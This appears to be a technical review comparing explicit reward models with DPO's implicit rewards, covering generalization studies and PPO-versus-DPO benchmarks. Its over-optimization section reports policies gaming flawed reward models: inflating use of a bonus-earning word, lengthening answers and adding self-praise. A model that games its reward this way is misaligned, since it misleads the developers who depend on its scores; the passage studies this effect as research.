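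The reward model gets the indirect effect from the features of the complete response, so it only has to learn the k weights that matter. The policy's probabilities for the second token must add up to 1 after every first token, so anything that improves all second tokens equally cancels out. The policy therefore has to include that improvement in the probability of the first token, which takes d weights instead of k.

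Shi and colleagues fix the weights for the second token at their correct values and compare how well each method learns the remaining weights from n comparisons. They define the error as the average squared difference between the true and estimated score gaps for the pairs in the dataset.

- For reward learning, the error is at most of order √(k log d / n).
- For DPO, the error is at least of order d/n in the worst case.

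If d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, these expressions are about 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constant factors. But d/n shrinks faster as n grows. The two are equal at about 1.1 million comparisons, and beyond that the bounds no longer show an advantage for reward learning.

The bound for reward learning also requires a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes unimportant weights to zero. The ordinary reward-model loss has no such penalty, and without it the guaranteed error for learning d weights is of order d/n, the same order as DPO's lower bound. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) object in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the construction uses an unusual kind of reward model and an estimation method tailored to the true reward. The construction proves that learning the values can require more data, but it doesn't show how much more for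 ordinary language models.

Shi and colleagues also ran a small test with GPT-2 Large on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained one pair of models on labels for the better answer and another on labels for the safer answer. All the models ranked at least 85% of their training comparisons correctly. The explicit reward model did better than the implicit one on both tasks as the number of comparisons fell. This agrees with the theory, but anything else that makes implicit rewards harder to learn could produce the same result.

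### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Researchers usually measure a score's accuracy as the share of new response pairs in which it ranks the preferred response higher. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic comparison of implicit and explicit rewards, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Across five settings in which the test data differed from the training data, the implicit reward was on average 3% less accurate than the explicit reward model, and at most 7% less.

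Three of these settings involved training on one preference dataset and testing on five others. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds of score were practically tied, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of the experiments.

The two remaining settings each changed only one thing. In one, the models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, but Llama 3 8B wrote the responses. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both. Lin and colleagues also used each score to label pairs for further rounds of DPO, and the policy improved more with the explicit model's labels.

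A more recent comparison, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), tested whether scores adapt to what a prompt asks for. Each test item pairs four responses in different styles with prompts that each call for one of them. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short formal answer, while one for an explanation to teenagers calls for a casual answer. Zhou and Li included an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from the Tülu 3 project, both based on Llama 3.1 8B.

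| Measure | Explicit reward model | DPO policy's implicit reward | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the suitable response in a pair | 62.7% | 55.4% | 50% |
| Ranks the suitable response first of four | 39.3% | 31.1% | 25% |

Zhou and Li report that the explicit model's rankings also stayed the same more often when the prompt was worded differently.

### Why implicit rewards follow the wording

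Razin and colleagues explain the difference in accuracy by working out how one training step on a pair changes the score of another response. They adapt the analysis from Razin's earlier work on likelihood displacement. For simplicity, they hold the hidden representations fixed, so training changes only the vector u in the explicit model and only the output vectors in the language model.

For an explicit reward model, a step on a winner y_w and a loser y_l changes the score of a new response y by an amount proportional to

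h(x, y) · ( h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) ).

A new response's score rises if its hidden representation is closer in direction to the winner's than to the loser's. Hidden representations tend to reflect meaning, so training on one agreeing answer can raise the score of another, even if the two share no words.

Suppose the training data for a prompt contain one pair, with "Yes" preferred to "No", and the developer tests the score on "Sure" and "Nope". Let the hidden representations be (1, 2) for "Yes", (−1, 2) for "No", (1, −1) for "Sure" and (−1, −1) for "Nope", where the first number reflects agreement and the second formality. Training moves u in the direction of (1, 2) − (−1, 2) = (2, 0). This raises the score of "Sure" and lowers that of "Nope", so the model ranks the new pair correctly.

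For the implicit reward, the step changes only the output vectors of "Yes" and "No". The probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" may still change, because all probabilities must add up to 1, but they change by the same factor. Their implicit rewards therefore stay equal however long training lasts, and the score can't be used to tell which answer is better.

Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token responses in general. If both models can fit the training set, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training stays at 50%, no better than guessing. The explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden representations separate good responses from bad ones. Razin and colleagues also cite a proof by Im and Li that the implicit reward can generalize well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training.

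With longer responses, the implicit reward can rank new responses less accurately than guessing would. Raising the probability of one word at a given position lowers the probability of the words that could replace it. If training makes "agree" more likely in the preferred answer, a paraphrase with "concur" in a similar place can lose reward. If training makes "disagree" less likely in the rejected answer, a paraphrase with "object" can gain reward. Both effects push the paraphrase of the rejected answer up the ranking relative to the paraphrase of the preferred one.

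### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues first tested this with prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that express agreement, marked as preferred, and four that express disagreement. They then trained both kinds of score from each of four small language models and tested them on the original answers and on paraphrases.

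| Answers | Prompts | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | New | 1 | 0.019 |

The implicit reward made no errors on new prompts when the answers stayed the same, but it ranked almost every pair backwards when the answers were reworded. All parts of the networks were trainable in this experiment, so the result doesn't depend on the theory's assumption of fixed representations. However, the training data contained only eight different answers, which made exact wording an unusually reliable cue. Real datasets contain thousands of different responses, so a score that depends on a few particular words can't fit them as easily.

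The next experiments used such datasets and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained one set of models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and tested them on held-out pairs, on versions of those pairs that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish, and on mathematics and code. They trained another set on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. For these models, they used a different mathematics benchmark to test the change of wording, and chat and code to test the change of subject.

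| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording or language | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The RewardMATH models fit the explanation well. Both kinds of score were nearly perfect on familiar data, but the implicit reward's accuracy fell almost to chance on another set of mathematics problems.

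The UltraFeedback results are less clear. The explicit models led by 10.6 percentage points on the original test pairs and 6.3 points on the reworded ones. If sensitivity to wording were the only cause, the lead should have grown. Razin and colleagues reply that held-out responses already differ in wording from the training responses while resembling them in meaning. That would explain why there is a gap on the original pairs, but not why it is larger than the gap on the reworded ones.

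When the subject changed, the explicit models lost their advantage. After training on chat, the implicit reward was about 10 points more accurate than the explicit one on mathematics and code, and it even did better there than on chat. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work. After training on mathematics, both scores were close to guessing on other subjects, so that tie is weak evidence about which is better. A developer therefore can't assume that an explicit reward model will be more accurate on every kind of unfamiliar data.

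Lin and colleagues' results are compatible with this pattern. Their main tests covered chat, instruction following and summarization, so most of the changes they studied were smaller than a switch from chat to mathematics. But their near-tie on familiar data conflicts with the 10.6-point gap on UltraFeedback. The two groups used different language models and training settings, which may explain the difference.

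Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes of the gap. The implicit reward uses the hidden representations of unfinished text, which may be misleading, so they trained explicit models on those representations too. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, so they trained implicit rewards without that term. Neither difference accounted for the gap. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments on summaries, however, an implicit reward without the reference term was more accurate than DPO's but less accurate than an explicit model, so the term may contribute to the gap in some cases.

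Generative reward models help narrow the cause further. A generative reward model is a language model prompted to judge whether a response is good, and the score is the probability it gives to the token "Yes". This score is also a token probability, but the token is the same for every response. Razin and colleagues found that such models generalize much as explicit ones do, which suggests that the problem comes from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens.

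In all six rows of the table, the explicit models also separated responses by a wider margin relative to the overall spread of their scores. This matters for training a policy because, as Razin and others proved in earlier work, policy-gradient training makes slow progress when the scores of a policy's responses are close together. An explicit model may therefore work better for reinforcement learning even where both kinds of score rank responses equally well.

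### Whether judging is easier than generating

Swamy and colleagues explain the advantage of reward models differently. They argue that for many tasks, judging a response is simpler than producing a good one, so a network can learn an accurate score from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn the best policy. In RLHF, reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal for some simple score, while DPO searches all the policies the network can express.

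The argument for this advantage relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions from little data, even when they could express complicated ones. DPO doesn't benefit from this tendency in the same way, because a simple score can correspond to a complicated set of token probabilities. The size of the network can't explain the advantage, because the two kinds of model can be equally large.

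Swamy and colleagues tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia language models. The explicit reward model ranked held-out comparisons more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. It was also better at picking the best of many sampled summaries, as judged by GPT-4o.

Swamy and colleagues then varied the size of the explicit model. One much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one brought no noticeable improvement. They take this as evidence that judging summaries is simple. The result may not apply to harder tasks. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a policy with 1.7 billion parameters learned from a judge with 32 billion. When the researchers instead trained a judge with 1.7 billion parameters on its own responses, the policy did no better than it did with that judge before the training.

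The hypothesis also predicts that a reward model should stop helping when judging is no longer simpler than generating. Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction by giving a DPO policy a further round of training on its own samples, which the explicit reward model had ranked. With ordinary summaries, this improved the policy. They then changed the task in two ways:

- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens, there is little future to plan for, so the optimal policy is almost as simple as the score. The further round raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
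- **Overlap with a reference summary.** They replaced the judge's preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one that a person wrote. To compute this score, a model would need to know the reference summary, and then it could simply repeat it. The further round brought no improvement.

Both results agree with the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement whatever the method. In the ROUGE-L test, a second pass of ordinary DPO still raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't reached its limit. But a reward model doesn't have access to the reference summary for a new post, and it may have failed to help because its rankings were poor.

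The two-word result is also hard to explain by sensitivity to wording, since Razin and colleagues prove that implicit rewards fail on unseen tokens even when a response is a single token long. The result fits better with the idea that DPO struggles to learn the value of unfinished text, which hardly matters in a two-word response.

With enough comparisons, DPO should learn the best policy directly and the reward model's advantage should vanish, but this prediction remains untested. When Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data, the advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points of win rate. They suggest that even the full dataset was far too small to determine the policy completely. If so, the experiment couldn't have provided evidence against the hypothesis.

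Separate evidence supports the premise that networks learn to judge before they learn to generate. *The Future of Facts* (2026) fine-tuned language models on invented facts, and the models learned to recognize correct statements of these facts before they could produce them. At some stages, they judged well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. The gap usually closed with more training, but it never closed for one model, Phi-4 Mini.

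### The Hamiltonian-cycle test

Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward can score responses correctly even when the policy can't generate correct ones. So even if judging is easier than generating, using one model for both, as DPO does, doesn't imply that the implicit reward is less accurate.

The proof starts from the reference policy, multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), and rescales. Every correct response then has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. But the total probability of a correct response grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). Suppose the reference policy answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, with β = 1 and δ = ln 99. The score predicts that people choose the correct response over an incorrect one 99% of the time, yet the new policy answers correctly less than once in 10 billion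 attempts.

The factor depends strongly on β. At β = 0.1, the same margin multiplies the odds by about 10^20, which would make this policy answer correctly almost every time. But any positive margin is enough for a perfect ranking, and a margin of 0.1 at the same β would multiply the odds by only e ≈ 2.7. On tasks where the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the size of the problem, any fixed factor eventually becomes too small to make a correct answer likely.

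Razin and colleagues tested the argument on Hamiltonian cycles, which are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the connections of a network that visits each point once and returns to the start. Each prompt described a network with at least one such cycle. The preferred response listed the points in an order that forms a cycle, and the rejected response in an order that doesn't. Both kinds of score came from models trained starting from Pythia-1B.

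| Measure | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, although its policy produced no correct cycles for either the training networks or the new ones. An implicit reward can therefore judge well even if its policy hasn't learned to generate well, so a supposed need to generate well can't explain why implicit rewards are less accurate on other tasks.

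The test may have favored the implicit reward. A list of all the points is a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when each point connects to the next and the last connects to the first, so checking it takes one small decision per step, which suits a score that adds up one term per token. Generating a cycle is hard because an early choice can lead to a dead end much later. The quality of a summary is harder to split into small decisions, so its implicit reward may still take more data to learn than an explicit score. Shi and colleagues construct a case where the implicit reward does take more data.

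The test also does not refute the main part of Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, because that part concerns the policy. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and generating may explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO. In an extreme case from their own experiment, the policy fails completely even though its implicit reward is excellent. They add that sensitivity to wording could be another reason for DPO's weaker policies.

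An accurate score can improve a policy only if some of the policy's responses are better than others. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) expresses this as a formula. Draw two responses from the policy, let Δ be the difference in their quality, and let p be the probability that a judge picks the first. The average gain from keeping the judge's choice, compared with keeping one at random, is

E[ Δ · (p − 1/2) ].

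This gain is the average size of the quality difference multiplied by a measure of how much better the judge is than a coin flip. If half of a policy's answers are correct, and the judge picks the correct one 80% of the time when exactly one of two is correct, using it to choose between two answers raises the share of correct ones from 50% to 65%. If none of the policy's answers are correct, the gain is zero for any judge. Sampling from the Hamiltonian-cycle policy and ranking the results with its own 99.3% accurate score would therefore not have helped.

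## Fresh samples and head-to-head results

A policy can learn from its own samples only if something judges them. An explicit reward model can do this because it can score any response to any prompt, including text no person has read. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of labeled pairs, so it doesn't score new samples. Most comparisons of the two methods therefore change both the kind of score and the responses the policy learns from.

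### What a developer can do with a separate scorer

PPO needs prompts, but they don't have to be labeled. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one starting model, Tülu 2 13B, against several reward models. When the prompts came from the training questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the policy's accuracy on the test questions rose from 46% to as much as 62%. The best result with general prompts was 58%.

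The new prompts helped only when the reward model could judge the answers. The weakest reward model led to worse results on math prompts than on the kind it was trained on. Adding math and coding prompts to a general set slightly lowered the average for all four reward models. In a later run with Llama 3 8B, the same addition lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9.

A developer can also test a reward model before training a policy on it. Ivison and colleagues did this with RewardBench, which is a collection of held-out pairs, and with a best-of-16 test, in which the reward model picks one of 16 responses from the starting model.

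| Reward model | RewardBench | Average score, best of 16 | Average score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, trained on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, trained on a mixture of datasets | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, trained on UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, trained on a mixture of datasets | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The last two columns cover different sets of benchmarks, so scores can only be compared within a column. The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the worst policy. The best-of-16 test correctly ranked first the reward model that worked best with PPO, but it ranked the other three in the wrong order. These tests can reveal a bad reward model, but they are a poor way to choose between decent ones.

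In the best-of-16 test, all the reward models chose from the same saved responses, so one could be swapped for another without retraining the policy. With DPO, the score is part of the policy, so changing one changes the other. A developer can also easily combine a separate score with rules, such as subtracting points from answers that break a length limit or adding points for code that passes its tests. To get the same effect with DPO, the developer would have to relabel the preference pairs or add another stage of training.

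### Responses outside the dataset

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that DPO is riskier than RLHF because it can move probability to responses that nobody compared. They prove that every policy RLHF can return also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't return every policy that minimizes the DPO loss.

Their example has three responses. The reference policy never gives the third, and the only label ranks the first above the second. A policy that gives the three responses with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, although it usually gives the third, which nobody evaluated. RLHF can't return this policy, because its KL penalty would be infinite.

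The second half of the proof depends on that zero. Language models give every response some probability, so any DPO policy is also the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. At β = 1, RLHF would still make the third response nine times as likely as the first if the reward model scored it ln 4500 ≈ 8.4 higher. The labels don't rule out this score, but it would mean that people prefer the third response by 4,500 to 1. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.84 is enough. That corresponds to a 70% preference, and a reward model could easily make an error of that size. RLHF's protection therefore comes from both a reasonable score and a strong enough penalty.

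In a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that the reward model overrated some unlabeled responses too. PPO kept the probabilities of these responses low because it applies the penalty to the responses the policy generates. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23.

### Online and iterative DPO

DPO can train on fresh responses as well as an old dataset. In iterative DPO, the developer samples responses from the latest policy, has a judge pick winners, trains on the new pairs and repeats. Online DPO does the same continuously during training. The judge is often an explicit reward model, so the developer loses some of DPO's simplicity.

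| Method | Source of the responses | Usual source of judgments | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed dataset | Existing labels | DPO |
| Iterative DPO | Latest policy, once per round | Reward model | DPO |
| Online DPO | Current policy, throughout training | Reward model or another language model | DPO |
| PPO | Current policy, throughout training | Reward model | Policy gradient |

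A reward model used as the judge ranks any set of responses consistently, so its labels remove any cycle in people's preferences before DPO trains on the pairs. Fresh samples therefore relax the assumption of a single scoring function only if the labels come from people or from a general preference model.

Iteration can also weaken the penalty for moving away from the original model. Xu and colleagues use each round's policy as the reference for the next. If the scoring function r stays the same, each perfectly optimized round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so four rounds have the same effect as one round with β/4. Some of the improvement over a single round may come from moving further from the original model.

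Xu and colleagues tested iterative DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They started from Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They scored the results with reward and cost models that were not used in training.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca fine-tuning only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO on the dataset | 55.4% | −4.19 |
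| DPO, after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs whose responses had the same safety label | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

DPO worked better after fine-tuning on the dataset's responses brought the reference policy closer to the data. New pairs from the policy improved safety further, but the first round of them raised it less than removing ambiguous pairs from the old dataset did. None of the DPO versions in the table matched PPO's helpfulness.

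Even with fresh samples, a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a better policy. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that the policy's win rate can fall as the loss falls. With a fixed dataset, this happens when probability moves to bad responses outside it. With fresh samples, the loss still measures how well the implicit reward predicts people's choices, so it can fall because the new pairs are easier to predict, even if the policy's responses don't win more often. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend using win rate to decide when to stop training, which requires a judge for new responses.

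### Over-optimization

Training too hard against an imperfect reward model makes a policy worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people to label the data for a second reward model. They then optimized responses against the second model. Past a certain point, the gold-standard score can fall while the second model's score keeps rising.

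For reinforcement learning, they found that the gain in the gold-standard score roughly follows

d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero when d is e times as large. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

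In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) deliberately introduced an error into the reward by adding half a standard deviation whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The share of the policy's responses containing the word rose from 3% to 95% after 100 training steps. A second policy, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, reached 96% after 70 steps.

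Ordinary reward models have subtler flaws. Without the planted bonus, reinforcement learning made answers about 170 words longer on average and made self-praise more common, such as claims that the answer was comprehensive. Ivison and colleagues found that longer PPO training kept improving results on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, but lowered accuracy on GSM8K and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions such as avoiding commas.

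DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows a similar decline. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC (whose loss stops widening the margin between two responses once it is large enough), with seven values of β for each. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell.

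When the penalty was weak, most of the 6.9B runs peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data. No pair had been used twice by then, so repetition can't explain the decline. The largest model was less prone to this decline than the smallest, and with IPO it showed little or none. The curve from reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the similar shape is weak evidence of a shared cause.

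Rafailov and colleagues attribute DPO's decline to the lack of constraints on responses outside the dataset. In a small artificial task with a single labeled pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the pair. Length was also a factor. The implicit rewards of weaker models followed response length more closely, but penalizing length didn't prevent the decline.

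In RLHF, a developer can look for warning signs by collecting human labels on the policy's new responses and checking whether the reward model's scores still match them. With DPO, Rafailov and colleagues could not tell from the loss or the implicit reward's accuracy which policies of a given size had the highest win rates, so a developer has to generate responses and have someone judge them.

### Early comparisons of DPO and PPO

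In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. When people compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, DPO won 36% of its comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

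PPO had the advantage of extra unlabeled prompts, and the researchers had barely tuned DPO's β, but PPO may not have performed as well as it could. For dialogue, the researchers couldn't find settings under which an existing PPO model beat its base model, so they compared DPO with a best-of-128 method instead. In a test on film reviews, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, even when PPO used the true reward. Perfect reinforcement learning would have done at least as well as DPO, so PPO must not have fully optimized the reward.

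Xu and colleagues then showed how much PPO's settings matter. On APPS, a set of programming problems, they measured how often Code Llama 34B solved an introductory problem within five attempts. Basic PPO lowered the score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the estimates of how much better each response was than expected brought it back to 38.1%. Larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference policy raised it to 44.4%.

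Iterative DPO scored 34.2% on the same problems. DPO would have done better than basic PPO, but it did worse than the tuned version. With the 7B model, PPO scored 29.4% and iterative DPO 20.9%, both below the fine-tuned starting point of 30.0%.

On CodeContests, a harder set of problems, the 34B model's success rate rose from 15.2% to 22.4% with PPO. With offline DPO it fell to zero, and the model wrote meaningless code. In both programming tests, PPO's rewards and the labels for DPO came from running code or from known solutions, so the results don't measure the accuracy of learned reward models. They suggest that fresh samples don't make DPO equivalent to PPO, although the researchers put far more effort into tuning PPO.

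The gap was smaller in dialogue. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%. PPO's lead thus shrank from 12 points to 8 when DPO also trained on fresh, automatically labeled samples. Both PPO and iterative DPO used a learned reward model here.

Ivison and colleagues matched the human and synthetic labels more carefully. For each of five datasets, they trained one model with DPO on the preference pairs and another with PPO, using a reward model fitted to the same pairs and prompts from the same dataset. PPO had the higher average over 11 benchmarks on all five datasets, with a mean lead of 0.7 points. It beat DPO by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness.

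The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. With the best dataset, switching to PPO added 1.2 points, and increasing the reward model from 13B to 70B added another 0.6. PPO used the same labels as DPO but also generated new responses during training, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a reward model from that of fresh samples.

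### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*DDO-RM* (2026), a paper on another method that uses a reward model, argues that a comparison with plain DPO doesn't give both methods the same information. It recommends comparing such methods using the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses. DPO can meet these conditions if the reward model labels its preference pairs.

Bhaskar and colleagues came close to this design by comparing DPO, PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All three methods used the same reward model and about 7,500 real user prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The starting model generated all of DPO's responses before training, while PPO and GRPO used responses generated by the current policy during training.

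They trained four language models, each in two versions, one of which wrote out its reasoning before answering. The table gives averages over these eight starting points. The chat score comes from a judge that compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Method | Chat | Exact instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −56.5 | 60.1 | 42.7 |
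| DPO | −49.1 | 58.3 | 46.4 |
| PPO | −39.8 | 53.5 | 46.9 |
| GRPO | −31.9 | 50.0 | 49.3 |

The methods that improved chat most also worsened exact instruction following most. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which doesn't reliably detect whether a response obeys an instruction such as "do not use commas". DPO's gain and loss were both smaller, possibly just because it changed the starting model less. A rule that counts commas would be easy to add to the reward.

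The difference between PPO and GRPO was nearly as large as the one between DPO and PPO, even though PPO and GRPO both use a separate reward model and fresh samples. The results therefore depend heavily on other details of the algorithm. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't tune the settings extensively, so a better-tuned DPO or PPO might have narrowed the gaps.

Zhang and Ranganath controlled the labels by training a judge, using it to relabel two preference datasets, and then measuring win rates with the same judge. With a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters, DPO came close to the win rate predicted for its ideal solution when β was large, but RLHF fell well short of the win rate predicted for its own. On Anthropic's HH dataset, RLHF with a learned reward model beat the starting model 69% of the time at β = 0.1. When the judge's preferences replaced those of the learned model, the figure fell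 to 50%.

A more accurate reward should not make the result worse, so optimization was probably the problem. Zhang and Ranganath tested many versions of the reward and the penalty, and found that how well training minimized its loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective did. They recommend repeating reinforcement learning runs with different random seeds. A single failed run is weak evidence that a reward model is not useful.

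Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight offline losses, including DPO and IPO, using the same starting model and data. For each loss, they searched over at least six values of β and four learning rates. On Reddit summaries, a 3-billion-parameter model had win rates between 87% and 93% with all eight losses.

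With Llama 3.1 8B and general chat data, pairwise losses had higher win rates than pointwise losses on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. Pairwise losses such as DPO's depend only on the gap between the winner's and loser's scores, while pointwise losses separately push the winner's score up and the loser's down. The four pairwise losses had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5%, and the four pointwise losses had 13.5% to 17.3%.

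Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the network's capacity on shifting all the scores for a prompt up or down, which does not affect a pairwise loss. The two kinds of loss gave only slightly different results in small models or on easy tasks.

Tuning had a larger effect than most changes to the loss function. Adding and tuning β raised the win rate of one pointwise loss on the Reddit task by 43 points. A new method may therefore beat an untuned DPO because its own settings were tuned. The study didn't include an explicit reward model or reinforcement learning, so its "blur" applies to the differences among offline methods, not the difference between DPO and RLHF.

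### Where developers use each method

According to Lambert, reinforcement learning usually performs slightly better than DPO in such comparisons, but developers still use DPO widely because it is inexpensive to run and makes it easy to try different datasets, which often matter more than the algorithm. He recommends that most practitioners start with DPO or a similar method on synthetic preferences, where a strong language model compares answers from other models.

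Recent open models have used different kinds of preference pairs. The pairs for Tülu 3 (2024) included responses from the model being trained, so that DPO would act on text the model was likely to produce. For SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 (both 2025), the preferred responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The idea, called delta learning, is that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which models wrote the responses.

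These pairs need no judge at all. If the two models' responses are independent, the result of Pukdee and colleagues implies that the data fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, whatever people prefer. An ideal DPO policy would then multiply each reference probability by

( π_32B(y|x) / π_0.6B(y|x) )^(1/β)

and rescale. The policy would shift toward responses that are typical of the large model and unusual for the small one. This works as long as whatever distinguishes the two models is mostly quality.

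For mathematics and programming, developers often use automatically checked rewards. A program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests, and reinforcement learning makes the responses that pass more likely. Bhaskar and colleagues describe this as the standard method for tasks with verifiable answers, and DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known example. Each response still gets a single number, but it comes from a check rather than a model of people's choices, so the method doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption.

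An essay outline or a meal plan can't be checked the way a math answer can. Bhaskar and colleagues trained models with a reward model, and these scored 10 to 25 points higher on chat and creative writing than models trained to reason on mathematics. They also trained on chat prompts and math problems together, using a learned reward for the chat prompts and checked answers for the math problems. Lambert expects reinforcement learning to become more common in preference training too, because developers will already have the infrastructure from their investment in reasoning models.
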